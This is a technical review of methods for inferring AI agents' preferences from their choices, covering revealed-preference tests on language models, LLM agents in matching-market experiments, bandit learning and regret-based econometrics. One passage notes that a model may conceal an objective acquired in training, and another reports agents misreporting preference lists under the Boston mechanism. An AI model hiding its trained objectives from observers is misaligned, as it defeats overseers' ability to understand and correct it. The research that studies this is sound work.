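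Anthropic has published similar tests in system cards, the reports that developers release with new models. Wang and colleagues write that the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos report the models' revealed preferences for only five task features: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. The cards cover only Claude models, so they cannot show whether other developers' models share these preferences.

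Menus can also include the option of doing nothing. *Social Priors* (2026) used 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks, varied who would benefit from each, and let models opt out. It fixed the utility of opting out at zero, so a model would usually decline a task with a negative estimated utility.

Having to do the task it chooses gives a model a reason to choose carefully only if it matters to the model which task it does. If the model consistently chooses one kind of task across many examples, that is some evidence that the choice matters to it, but a habit of naming familiar-sounding tasks could produce the same pattern.

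### Testing for a fixed utility function

The estimator assumes that all of an agent's choices reflect one utility function. The simplest test of this assumption is to look for cycles in a model's choices among three options, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. No fixed ranking can produce a cycle, and random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, the rate fell below 1% for the largest models.

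More capable models also made cyclic choices less often when they had to answer the questions they picked. Across Wang and colleagues' 20 models, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67. The evidence was weaker for professional tasks. After Wang and colleagues excluded seven models that strongly favoured one position on the page, the correlation was only −0.25 and could easily have arisen by chance.

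The absence of cycles in a model's choices is weak evidence that it has preferences about the outcomes, because any consistent rule for ranking the descriptions would also avoid cycles. For example, a model that always chose the longer description would make transitive choices without responding to the outcomes.

Order and labels can determine a model's choice when the options do not differ in any way that matters. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models chose among four meaningless labels whose order varied. A version of Cohere Command picked the label RV in 47 of 48 usable responses, wherever it appeared in the list. Grok 3 picked the first label in all 50 of its usable responses. These results do not show that order or labels would override a strong preference.

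Economists also use budgets to test for a utility function. Suppose a model has 100 credits to spend on computing time and storage. When computing time costs 1 credit per unit and storage costs 2, it buys 20 units of computing time and 40 of storage. When the prices are reversed, it buys 40 units of computing time and 20 of storage. Each time, it spends all 100 credits, although the other bundle would have cost only 80. Each choice therefore implies that the model prefers the bundle it bought to the other, and no utility function that rises when the model has more of both goods can explain both choices.

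In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that choices from such budgets are consistent with some utility function of this kind exactly when they contain no contradictions like this one, including longer chains. A contradiction's severity can be measured by how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove it, which is 20% here. Abels and colleagues report that earlier studies of language models found substantial economic consistency alongside effects of context. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* cites a 2024 study by Seror that found approximately stable moral preferences. Mazeika and colleagues caution that some of these tests used only a handful of budget decisions, and random choices can easily pass a test with few budgets.

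A model can rank options consistently and still give inconsistent amounts for them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to estimate in dollars what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The answers are therefore evidence about the models' consistency, not about their own objectives.

The researchers asked for the same information in two ways. One question asked for the most that the person would pay for an item. Another compared two offers and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the person indifferent. If the person would pay at most $500 for flight x and $400 for flight y, and both cost $300, then y would have to become $100 cheaper. In general, for prices *p* and *q*, the answer should be

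(*U*(*y*) − *q*) − (*U*(*x*) − *p*)

where *U* is the most the person would pay. Each model answered every question 15 times, so that random variation would largely average out.

Ford and colleagues tested each model on nine groups of questions. Five of the models failed the test of a single utility function in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The best-fitting function's typical error was 2% to 6% of the average price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. The two kinds of question gave significantly different answers in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. The answers clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13% of comparisons, so a model's order of preference was much more reliable than its dollar amounts.

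### What an estimator returns when choices depend on the prompt

The stability-based estimator will return a number even if the model has no fixed preference. Suppose a and b are always feasible, and a model chooses a in 90% of episodes under one wording and 30% under another. If each wording is fitted separately, the utility of a minus that of b is 2.20 under the first and −0.85 under the second. If an observer pools 1,000 episodes, half with each wording, the model chooses a 60% of the time and the estimated difference is 0.41. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated as if all the episodes were alike, is about 0.28 to 0.53.

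This estimate reflects the observer's mix of prompts as much as the model, despite its apparent precision. It would be 1.27 if 80% of episodes used the first wording and −0.32 if 20% did.

A preference for certain positions is easier to handle, because the observer can add it to the choice model. Suppose a language model chooses option a over option b 95% of the time when a comes first and 60% when it comes second. These shares are 2.94 and 0.41 in logit units. If position adds the same amount to the utility of whichever option comes first, the utility difference between a and b is the midpoint, 1.67, and the advantage of coming first is 1.27. Wang and colleagues used a similar correction. Pooling the two orders would give 1.24, which understates the preference. If a always came first, the observer could not separate the preference for a from the effect of position.

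Occasional random choices also make preferences look weaker. If a model prefers one of two options strongly enough to choose it 95% of the time, but picks at random in a fifth of episodes, it will choose that option 86% of the time. The estimated strength of the preference, in log-odds, falls from 2.94 to 1.82. Abels and colleagues estimate such lapses together with preferences, limited planning, and a tendency to repeat earlier actions. Their method predicted choices in new cases better than assuming that the models planned perfectly, but it requires more data and an assumption about which kinds of error the model makes.

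Prompts can bias comparisons between options as well as make them less precise. In an assignment experiment, the prompt may tell an agent its priority. If the words "high priority" make a demanding task more attractive, agents with different priorities have different utilities, so priority is not exogenous even though a lottery set it. An experimenter could check for this by showing agents different priority messages and then giving them the same menu.

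Such corrections work when a prompt shifts choices by a steady amount, but Yamin and colleagues found a less regular effect. They gave models the correct probability of illness and predicted how much their decisions would improve, assuming that the weights they gave to different errors stayed the same. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when the weights were refitted to the decisions made with the new prompt. Some increase was likely because the weights were fitted to the same decisions they were used to predict. The assumption of a fixed utility function still failed, since information meant to change only the models' beliefs also changed how they appeared to weigh the outcomes.

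## How often AI agents reach stable outcomes

Checking whether an outcome is stable requires knowing the agents' preferences, which school data do not show. With AI agents, experimenters can assign the preferences and check every outcome against them, as Hoshino and colleagues did in the matching experiment mentioned earlier.

### A market with assigned preferences

Each market had five agents and five options, and each option had one place. Every agent's prompt included its own "true preference list", the other agents' preferences and all the priorities. It instructed the agent to get an option as high on its list as possible. The options had generic names such as Company_A, so a model had no other reason to prefer one over another.

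Hoshino and colleagues used five sets of preferences and priorities. They presented each as a labour market, a high-school admissions system and a nursery allocation, and ran every version with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which made 30 settings. In each setting they ran 100 trials under each of the five mechanisms and each of the two forms of negotiation, for a total of 21,000 markets. The prompts described each mechanism's steps but did not name it or give advice on strategy.

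Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of trials in every setting. The lowest rates, between 86% and about 95%, came from GPT-5.2 in the labour market.

### Negotiation without a mechanism

In the negotiated markets, language models also played the companies, schools and nurseries. In "passive" negotiation, the computer paired agents at random in each round. Each sent the other one message, and the proposing agent could apply for the place. In "active" negotiation, proposing agents chose whom to contact. A pair that reached an agreement left the market for good, and negotiations lasted at most 30 rounds.

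Passive negotiation produced stable matchings in at most 60% of trials in any setting. Active negotiation produced them in less than 70% of trials in most settings, but in 99% or 100% of trials in three settings.

The agents had enough time to reach a stable matching and enough information to work one out. Any given pair had at least a one-in-five chance of meeting in each round of passive negotiation. If all the agents had held out for their partners in one stable matching, they would have reached it in over 99% of trials. A more likely explanation for the unstable outcomes is that some agents settled too early. An early agreement was final, whereas deferred acceptance keeps every match provisional until the end.

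The three successes of active negotiation came from markets with little competition. These markets used two sets of preferences. In one, all five proposing agents had different first choices, and in the other, the stable matching gave everyone their first or second choice. Even when all the first choices differed, active negotiation was significantly less stable than deferred acceptance in five of the six settings. This may be because every company ranked the applicants in the same order, so a company might turn down its only applicant in the hope of a better one.

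### When the agents told the truth

Hoshino and colleagues counted a list as truthful only if it matched the assigned preferences exactly. For two of the five sets of preferences, they compared the models with people in a 2024 experiment by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, whose instructions they reused. Under deferred acceptance, the models' lists were truthful 95% of the time on average, compared with about 55% for people.

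The other four mechanisms gave mixed results:

- **Random serial dictatorship** lets agents choose in a random order from whatever is left. Between 99% and 100% of lists were truthful. In earlier experiments with different instructions, the figure for people was 40% to 60%.
- **Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance** reruns deferred acceptance after removing applications that displaced someone without helping the applicant. Lying can sometimes pay. In the two comparable sets of preferences, 87% of the models' lists were truthful, against about 70% of people's.
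- **Top trading cycles** lets agents trade their priorities. Lying never pays, but Gemini's lists were mostly truthful only 70% to 90% of the time.
- **The Boston mechanism**, a form of immediate acceptance, often rewards lying. It had by far the lowest rate of truthful lists.

The Boston result makes it unlikely that the models were just copying the lists in their prompts. Agents that misreported under the Boston mechanism often got an option they liked better. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, misreporting often left agents worse off, so they either misunderstood the rules or overthought them.

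The models' written reasoning sometimes included a mechanism's name or dominant strategy, although the prompts included neither. The models' truthfulness may therefore come partly from textbook knowledge of famous mechanisms, which would help less with an unfamiliar procedure for allocating computing time.

Truthful reporting was also about 4 percentage points lower on average when the market was described as a labour market than when it was described as a school or nursery market, although the preferences, priorities and rules were the same. With GPT-5.2, the labour-market description lowered truthfulness under three of the mechanisms.

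The published prompt for deferred acceptance also contains the extra step of the efficiency-adjusted version. This is probably a mistake in the appendix. The models were clearly more truthful under deferred acceptance than under the efficiency-adjusted version, which would be hard to explain if they had read the same instructions in both cases.

### Stable matchings and satisfied agents

The estimator depends on the share of agents that get their favourite feasible option, which can be much higher than the share of matchings that are fully stable. If 86% of five-agent matchings are stable, between 86% and 97% of agents get their favourite feasible option. The share is 97% if only one agent in each unstable matching misses out.

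One of Hoshino and colleagues' sets of preferences shows the difference. The options are labelled a to e here.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's preferences | a | c | d | b | e |
| Agent 2's preferences | b | d | a | e | c |
| Agent 3's preferences | d | a | b | c | e |
| Agent 4's preferences | c | a | b | e | d |
| Agent 5's preferences | c | b | a | d | e |
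| Priority order at a | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Priority order at b | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Priority order at c | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Priority order at d | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Priority order at e | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

In top trading cycles, each agent points to its favourite option, and each option points to the agent with the highest priority for it. Agent 4 points to c, c points to agent 3, agent 3 points to d, and d points to agent 4. This closes a loop, so agent 4 gets c, agent 3 gets d, and both leave. Agents 1 and 2 then form a loop in the same way and get a and b. Agent 5 is left with e.

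Four of the five agents have their first choice, but the matching is unstable because agent 5 prefers d to e and has higher priority at d than agent 3. An observer who assumed stability would be right about agents 1 to 4 but would wrongly infer that agent 5 prefers e, its last choice, to d.

With truthful lists, the Boston mechanism gives the same assignment, but agent 5 could get d by listing it first. Hoshino and colleagues found that agent 5 often misreported in this market and usually got an equal or better result.

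A stable outcome in a small market can reveal almost nothing about the agents' preferences. In a market with five agents, deferred acceptance with truthful lists produces a stable matching that gives e, a, c, b and d to agents 1 to 5, respectively. Agents 1, 2, 3 and 5 each have only one feasible option, and agent 4 has two, b and d. An observer can therefore infer only one of the 50 pairwise comparisons in the agents' preferences, that agent 4 prefers b to d.

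Random serial dictatorship may suit the estimator better. Hoshino and colleagues judged stability by the options' priorities, which this mechanism ignores, but an observer who knows the random order can use it as the priority instead. Each truthful agent gets its favourite remaining option, so the outcome is stable by definition. Since nearly all the lists were truthful, nearly all the outcomes would be stable by this measure.

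### What following an assigned preference shows

The experiment is encouraging evidence that language models can follow the rules of a mechanism, but it is weak evidence about the case economists designed the estimator for, in which outcomes are stable even though lists are false. Five agents are too few for the large-market theory to apply, so stability came mainly from truthful lists. Some false lists probably did not make the matching unstable. If 95% of lists were truthful and errors were independent, all five lists would be truthful in only 77% of trials, yet at least 86% of matchings were stable. Errors clustered in the same trials could also explain this difference.

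A model given a preference in a prompt can consult an explicit list and has no reason to hide it. A model that acquired an objective in training may have no such list, may describe the objective badly, and may benefit from concealing it. A prompted preference can also conflict with a trained objective, for example if the prompt tells the model to rank first a task it learned in training to avoid. This conflict could not arise with Hoshino and colleagues' options because they had no content.

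A closer test would train a model towards a known objective and then place it in a market without stating the objective in the prompt. The experimenters would still know the right answer, but the model would have to act on what it had learned in training.

GPT-5.2 also ran with its reasoning setting at "none". Models that reason longer might understand the complicated mechanisms better, which could make them more truthful under top trading cycles and better at lying under the Boston mechanism.

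### Agents that learn by trying options

Hoshino and colleagues' agents knew their preferences from the start, but an agent that has never used a tool has to try it to learn how well it serves the agent's objective. This is a bandit problem, named after a nickname for slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and has to balance exploring new options against using the best one found so far.

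*Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2019) proved the first guarantees for bandit learners that compete for options. In its model, every agent requests an option in each round. If several request the same one, the agent with the highest priority gets it and receives a reward that varies randomly around an average. The others get nothing and learn nothing about the option's reward.

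Learning makes outcomes unstable in two ways. An exploring agent sometimes takes b when it could have had a, even though it prefers a, and an observer who assumes stability counts this as evidence that the agent prefers b. Agents can also choose the same option, as the copies at server A did in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, and the loser may get nothing while another option goes unused.

One agent's mistakes can also leave other agents much worse off. Suppose agent 1 has the highest priority everywhere and slightly prefers a to b, while agent 2 strongly prefers b to a. If agent 1 wrongly believes b is better, it takes b and agent 2 gets a. Agent 2 loses a lot, but its outcome does not mislead an observer about its preferences, because b was not in its feasible set. The observer wrongly infers only that agent 1 prefers b, when agent 1 is nearly indifferent between the two.

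### With a central platform

Theorists measure learning by stable regret, which compares an agent's total reward over *T* rounds with what it would have earned from its partner in a stable matching:

*R* = *T* × (average reward of the stable partner) − (expected total reward received)

If an agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A market can have several stable matchings, so theorists measure regret against either the best or the worst of them for the agents.

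The simplest algorithm is explore-then-commit. A platform rotates the agents through the options so that each one tries every option *h* times without collisions. The agents then rank the options by average reward, and the platform runs deferred acceptance once and keeps the result. Let *N* be the number of agents, *K* the number of options and Δ the smallest amount by which an agent's best stable partner beats a worse option. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that any agent ranks a worse option above that partner is at most

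*N* × *K* × exp(−*h*Δ²/4)

With five agents and five options, trying each option 32 times, or 160 rounds in total, brings this below 1% when Δ is 1. When Δ is 0.1, it takes 3,130 tries of each option, or 15,650 rounds. The platform has to know Δ in advance to choose *h*, but agents that are still learning their preferences can hardly know how far apart the options are.

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm avoids this problem by running deferred acceptance in every round. Each agent ranks the options by an upper confidence bound:

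average reward so far + √(3 ln *t* / (2*n*))

Here *t* is the round and *n* is the number of times the agent has tried the option. Rarely tried options get a large bonus, so the agent keeps exploring them until it has enough evidence against them.

This can still leave a mistake uncorrected. In one of their examples, agents 1, 2 and 3 like a, b and c best, respectively, and a stable matching gives all of them their first choice. If agent 3 overestimates a and ranks it first, deferred acceptance gives b to agent 1, a to agent 2 and c to agent 3. Agent 3 never gets a, so it never discovers its error, and agents 1 and 2 miss their first choices indefinitely. But this matching is also stable, and each agent has only one feasible option, so an observer would draw no conclusions from it, true or false.

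### Without a central platform

AI agents that share servers or tools may have no platform to coordinate them. *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can see only who got which option in the previous round. Each agent avoids any option that went to an agent with higher priority for it, and requests the remaining option with the highest upper confidence bound.

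This rule can trap agents in a cycle. Suppose two agents both prefer a to b, agent 1 has priority at a, and agent 2 has priority at b. In the first round both request a, and agent 1 gets it. Agent 2 now avoids a and requests b. Agent 1 has never tried b, so it requests b too and loses. In the third round agent 1 avoids b and agent 2 wants to try a again, so both request a. This can repeat forever, with one agent or the other getting nothing each round. An observer who assumed stability would conclude from the second round that agent 1 prefers getting nothing to getting a, when a is actually its favourite option.

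Liu and colleagues break such cycles by having each agent repeat its previous request with some fixed probability, so two agents can separate when one repeats its request and the other changes. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected number of unstable rounds in *T* rounds then grows no faster than (ln *T*)², so the expected share of unstable rounds falls at least as fast as (ln *T*)²/*T*. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 rounds cuts the bound on that share by a factor of about 36.

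The bound also contains a constant that grows very quickly with the size of the market. For five agents that repeat their requests 10% of the time, it exceeds 10<sup>2500</sup>, so the theorem guarantees nothing within any realistic number of rounds. The algorithm did much better in simulations, where Liu and colleagues ran it for up to 5,000 rounds in random markets with 5 to 20 agents. Larger markets took longer to settle, but the slowdown was far milder than the bound suggests. The similarity of the agents' preferences had no visible effect.

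If all options rank the agents in the same order, the agents need no random repeats and the guarantee is much stronger. The top agent can learn as if it were alone, the second only has to work around the first, and so on.

Kong and Li (2023) improved the general result in *Player-optimal Stable Regret for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*. Their agents explore to learn their preferences, then run deferred acceptance themselves by making requests and being turned down. The table compares the four algorithms without constant factors.

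| Algorithm | Central platform | Needs to know Δ | Growth of regret | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | Yes | Yes | *K* ln *T* / Δ² | Best stable matching |
| Upper confidence bounds with a platform | Yes | No | *NK* ln *T* / Δ² | Worst stable matching |
| Conflict-avoiding upper confidence bounds | No | No | (ln *T*)² / Δ², times a factor exponential in market size | Worst stable matching |
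| Explore-then-Gale–Shapley | No | No | *K* ln *T* / Δ² | Best stable matching |

Room for further improvement is limited. *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* (2025) cites a lower bound on regret of order *N* ln *T*/Δ² + *K* ln *T*/Δ, which depends on small gaps in the same way.

Agents spend most of the time learning their preferences, because they can find a stable matching quickly once they know them. *Competing Bandits in Decentralized Contextual Matching Markets* (2024) proves that agents who rank the options correctly need at most *N*² − 2*N* + 2 further steps, which is 17 for five agents and 9,802 for a hundred. That study and *Adaptive Bandit Algorithms for Contextual Matching Markets* (2026) cover markets where the value of an option changes with circumstances. The 2026 study's algorithm finds the stable matching in rounds where the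 gaps between options are large enough, but its guarantee is only approximate in other rounds.

All these results assume that every agent follows the algorithm. Liu and colleagues show that an agent can gain by deviating when options rank agents differently. In their example, agent 3 takes a worse option so that agent 1 will avoid option a two rounds later and agent 3 can take it. An observer would misread the first move as a preference for the worse option. When all options rank agents alike, deviating brings almost no gain.

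### Low regret without stability

Low regret does not prove that outcomes are stable, because agents can do better in an unstable matching than in any stable one. *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability* (2025) points out that a series of unstable matchings can produce negative regret, and it instead uses binary stable regret, which is never negative.

The table of five agents shows how this can happen. Suppose agents 1 to 5 get e, b, a, c and d. Agents 2, 3 and 4 are better off than in the best stable matching, and agents 1 and 5 get the same options as in that matching, so no agent has positive regret. But agent 1 gets its last choice, even though a is its first choice and it has higher priority there than agent 3. If this matching occurred in every round, no agent would ever have positive regret, but an observer would wrongly conclude that agent 1 prefers e to a. Researchers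 therefore need to count the agents that miss a better feasible option to judge whether the estimator is safe to use.

Some designers may not aim for stability. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) simulates a Chinese marriage market in which a language model evaluates a possible partner only when two agents meet, and each agent has its own bandit algorithm. The combination did well on welfare and stability compared with classical and decentralised alternatives. According to the study, stability and total welfare can conflict, and a marriage market does not strictly need stability. An observer of a system designed for welfare could not assume that its outcomes are stable.

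### How much of the record to use

An observer could discard the early rounds, when agents are still exploring, but it is hard to decide how many to discard. The time an agent needs to explore depends on how much its options differ in value, which is what the observer is trying to estimate.

Keeping every round causes a different problem, because the estimated utility difference can grow just from watching the agent for longer. Suppose an agent can always have either a or b, and a is better by one standard deviation of the reward. Liu and colleagues' analysis implies that an agent using upper confidence bounds will choose b at most 47 times in 1,000 rounds on average, and at most 75 times in 100,000. If it chose b exactly that often, the logit would estimate the utility difference as 3.0 after 1,000 rounds and 7.2 after 100,000, even though the agent's objective had not changed.

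It is also unclear whether language models explore enough for any of these guarantees to apply. In Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment, no copy tried the recovered server while the status report still listed its capacity as zero. An agent that never tests an option can settle into a routine that looks like a firm preference. Discarding the early rounds would not help, because the agent's later choices would rest on the same untested belief.

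## Inferring the objectives of agents that are still learning

An observer who cannot tell which of an agent's choices were experiments can assume only that the agent did not do much worse overall than it would have done by repeating any one action throughout. This shortfall is called regret, and keeping it small overall still allows any single choice to be a mistake. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) use this assumption in *Econometrics for Learning Agents* to infer the values of advertisers who bid for space beside search results. Their method finds every combination of value and regret that fits the bids. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, had already used regret to recover reward functions from the play of several agents.

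### Regret and the values that fit

Suppose an agent takes action *a*(*t*) in round *t*, and let *u*(*a*, *t*; *v*) be the utility that action *a* would have given it in that round if its private value were *v*. Its average regret over *T* rounds is

*R*(*v*) = max over *a* of (1/*T*) Σ *u*(*a*, *t*; *v*) − (1/*T*) Σ *u*(*a*(*t*), *t*; *v*)

The first term is what the best single action would have earned in hindsight, with everyone else behaving as they did, and the second is what the agent earned. This regret is not the stable regret of the previous section. The observer does not know *v* but can calculate *R*(*v*) for any candidate value. A pair (*v*, *ε*) fits the record if *R*(*v*) ≤ *ε*, and Nekipelov and colleagues call the collection of all such pairs the rationalizable set.

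In an auction, utility is the value of what the bidder wins minus what it pays. Let Δ*P*(*a*) be how much more often the agent would have won by always taking action *a*, and Δ*C*(*a*) how much more it would have paid per round. The condition then becomes one inequality for each alternative action:

*v* × Δ*P*(*a*) ≤ Δ*C*(*a*) + *ε*

An action that would have won more often puts an upper limit on *v*, because an agent with a very high value would regret not taking it. Actions that would have won less often give lower limits. Each limit is a linear inequality in *v* and *ε*, so the set of pairs that satisfy all of them is convex. Allowing more regret widens the range of possible values of *v*.

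### An invented example with ten rounds

Suppose a task has an unknown value *v* to an agent. The agent accepts the task in five of the six rounds where it costs 1 and in one of the four rounds where it costs 3.

If every choice were optimal, accepting at a cost of 3 would mean *v* is at least 3, and refusing at a cost of 1 would mean *v* is at most 1. No value satisfies both, so an observer who assumes every choice is optimal cannot infer anything about *v*.

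The agent's total utility is 6*v* − 8. It would have earned 10*v* − 18 by always accepting and zero by never accepting. Zero regret therefore requires

6*v* − 8 ≥ 10*v* − 18, so *v* ≤ 2.5

6*v* − 8 ≥ 0, so *v* ≥ 1.33

If the observer allows an average regret of 0.1, or 1 in total, the range widens to between 1.17 and 2.75.

Regret is lowest at *v* = 1.8, where it averages −0.28 per round. It is negative because the agent mostly accepted the task when its cost was low, and so did better than it would have by always accepting or always declining. An observer who wants a single estimate can use *v* = 1.8.

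The result depends on which alternatives the observer compares the agent's choices with. Nekipelov and colleagues use fixed actions because they assume that the agent chooses before it sees that round's conditions. If our agent saw the cost first, it could have accepted only when the task was worth it, which for any *v* between 1 and 3 means accepting every low-cost round and no high-cost ones. The agent lost *v* − 1 by declining one low-cost round and 3 − *v* by accepting one high-cost round, which add up to 2 whatever *v* is. Average regret by this standard is therefore at its minimum, 0.2, for every value from 1 to 3, so all of these values fit equally well. The stricter standard gives a wider range here because the agent no longer gets credit for telling low-cost rounds from high-cost ones.

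Hartline (2026) explains in the review article *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that these ranges are exact for the rounds observed, rather than statistical estimates, if the observer can calculate the outcome of every alternative. If the observer has to estimate those outcomes, the agent must have explored enough, and the observer must know the probabilities with which it did so. Hartline also describes a stricter measure, swap regret, which compares the agent with a version that replaces one action with another wherever it occurs. Assuming low swap regret can narrow the set of values, though it doesn't in this example.

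### Tests with real bidders

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine advertising accounts on Microsoft's Bing search engine. The advertisers changed their bids up to several times an hour, so they probably used algorithms. Each account had many listings. For about 30% of the listings, some value per click gave almost zero or negative regret. For the others, the lowest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40% of the best fixed bid's utility. The estimates implied that advertisers bid about 60% of what a click was worth to them, but nobody outside those companies knew the true values.

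Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on bidders whose values they had assigned. The 120 participants, in groups of five, took part in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes and could change their bids at any time. A click was worth between 21 and 45 coins, depending on the player. Half the groups used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment rule, which makes bidding one's true value a dominant strategy, and the rest used the generalised second-price (GSP) rule, which is common in search advertising but lacks this property.

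The players never settled into an equilibrium, and they changed their bids more often as time went on. Nisan and Noti estimated each player's value from the second half of the auctions using a minimum-regret method, which makes a weaker assumption than equilibrium. Under VCG, its typical error was 23.37% of the true value, almost the same as the 23.38% from averaging a player's bids. Under GSP, its error was 25.51%, compared with 28.94% and 30.60% for two methods that assume equilibrium. Only the difference from the 30.60% method was statistically significant.

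Regret varied greatly with a player's assigned value. Players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest lost more than half. The low-value players kept bidding for top positions that were not worth the price to them, and under GSP the method overestimated their values by 37% on average. Nisan and Noti assigned the values at random, so differences in ability cannot explain this pattern.

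### Weighting values by their regret

The minimum-regret estimate ignores how quickly regret rises on either side of the minimum. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2018) instead averages over all candidate values, weighting each value *v* by exp(−*λR*(*v*)). A larger *λ* means that agents are less likely to tolerate regret, and as *λ* grows, the estimate approaches the minimum-regret value. In the example with ten rounds, regret rises more slowly above 1.8 than below it, so values above 1.8 get more weight, and the estimate is 1.88 when *λ* = 10.

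Nisan and Noti tested this on the same auctions and on 108 sessions of two-player games from an earlier experiment by Selten and Chmura. Each player chose between two actions 200 times. Nisan and Noti hid one payoff at a time and estimated it from how often the players had chosen each action. In one session, where the true payoff was 10, the equilibrium method gave 13.7, minimum regret gave 13 and quantal regret gave 10.2.

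The table shows the typical error (root mean square) of each method.

| | Equilibrium | Minimum regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player games, in payoff points | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| VCG auctions, in coins | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| GSP auctions, in coins | 9.73 and 9.87 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

Guessing 30.5 coins for every bidder, the middle of the 1 to 60 range that Nisan and Noti searched, would have given an error of 8.8. Both equilibrium methods did worse than that under GSP. Quantal regret did much better, but part of its advantage may come from averaging, which pulls estimates towards the middle of the range, where most of the true values were. In the two-player games, quantal regret still gave good results with wider ranges. Minimum regret did better than quantal regret in one case, with an error of 1.66 against 1.94, when Nisan and Noti combined both players' data in games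 where one player's gain was the other's loss.

These players were all human. Hartline also cites a 2021 study by Noti and Syrgkanis in which a regret-based method predicted advertisers' responses to changes, such as a shift in supply, better than equilibrium methods did.

### From prices to feasible sets

*Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) has the closest existing model to an assignment problem. The agent chooses among several options, each with its own unknown value, and both the agent and the observer see the options' current costs before each choice. A prohibitive cost can represent an unavailable option. The paper compares the agent's choices with the best option in each round instead of one fixed action.

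With feasible sets in place of costs, the corresponding condition would be

(1/*T*) Σ [ max over *s* in *F*(*t*) of *v*(*s*) − *v*(*μ*(*t*)) ] ≤ *ε*

where *F*(*t*) is the agent's feasible set in round *t* and *μ*(*t*) is the option it got. If *ε* is zero, this is the stability assumption. A positive *ε* allows some unstable outcomes without requiring the observer to know which ones they are.

Without costs, however, assigning every option the same value always satisfies the condition, because the agent's regret is then zero whatever it does. In the earlier invented example with 300 episodes, a model got a in 150 of the 200 episodes where a and b were open, and b in the other 50. An average regret of up to 0.1 is consistent with a being worth anything from 0.13 less than b to 0.4 more, so the regret condition does not establish which option the model prefers. The logit model estimated a difference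 of 1.10 because it fixes the size of the random part of utility and attributes the 50 choices of b to hidden tastes rather than mistakes.

The observer could fix the scale by assuming that the two options differ in value by 1. The model's average regret is then 0.25 if a is better and 0.75 if b is better, so the model more plausibly prefers a. To measure the strength of the preference as well, the experimenter would have to attach known charges to the options, like the prices in an auction.

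Even then, the theory would have three gaps. The observer needs a guarantee that the agent has low regret compared with its best feasible option, but the theorems about bandit learners mostly bound stable regret, which can be low even when outcomes are unstable.

The calculation also holds the other agents' behaviour fixed. If a different request from an agent would have changed the cutoffs, the observer cannot use the recorded cutoffs alone to work out what the agent would have received, and would need to rerun the mechanism with everyone's lists. Rivals may also respond in later rounds. Suppose two agents cooperate and earn 3 each per round, and either could earn 5 by cheating while the other cooperates. Each has a regret of 2 per round, although cheating might have ended the cooperation. Nisan and Noti note that agents who use threats to sustain cooperation may have high regret. *Reasonably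 reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that reasoning models can reach equilibria of repeated games without further training, and some of these equilibria depend on such threats.

Finally, no one has established how fast the estimated set would approach the true one. Nekipelov and colleagues proved that the error in their auction setting shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of auctions sampled, almost as fast as under an equilibrium assumption. Their proof requires that only one value is unknown and that bids affect clicks and costs smoothly. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible rates for estimating all the payoffs consistent with play in two-player games, but only under the assumption that the players are at or near an equilibrium.

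Predicting choices may be easier than recovering values. Alaei and colleagues predict the option that is best for the largest share of the value combinations still consistent with the record. They prove that if the agent's total regret after *T* rounds is at most *f*(*T*), the predictions' regret is at most of order *k*⁴(*f*(*T*) + 1) ln *T* for *k* options. This guarantee is weak for records of realistic length. With five options and *f*(*T*) = √*T*, the expression falls below one unit per round only after more than 100 million rounds. Like the stability-based estimator, their method cannot handle an option that the agent could never afford before.

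### Measuring preferences with payments

An observer who can pay the agent does not have to wait for informative rounds. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that payments can reveal the relative utilities of any agent whose average regret falls towards zero.

A learning agent responds to past payments as well as current ones, so the obvious method of raising the payment for option b until the agent switches from a can fail. If the agent has so far earned much more than any fixed action would have, it can choose badly for many rounds before its regret becomes positive, and the observer learns nothing during that time.

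Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the payments after every round, lowering the payment for the option the agent just chose and raising the others. If a is worth 0.4 more than b to the agent, the average payments approach 0.8 for a and 1.2 for b. The difference between these averages offsets the agent's preference, so the observer can infer the preference from it. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. With several agents, the observer also sends them signals, so it can study one agent at a time while paying the others to act predictably.

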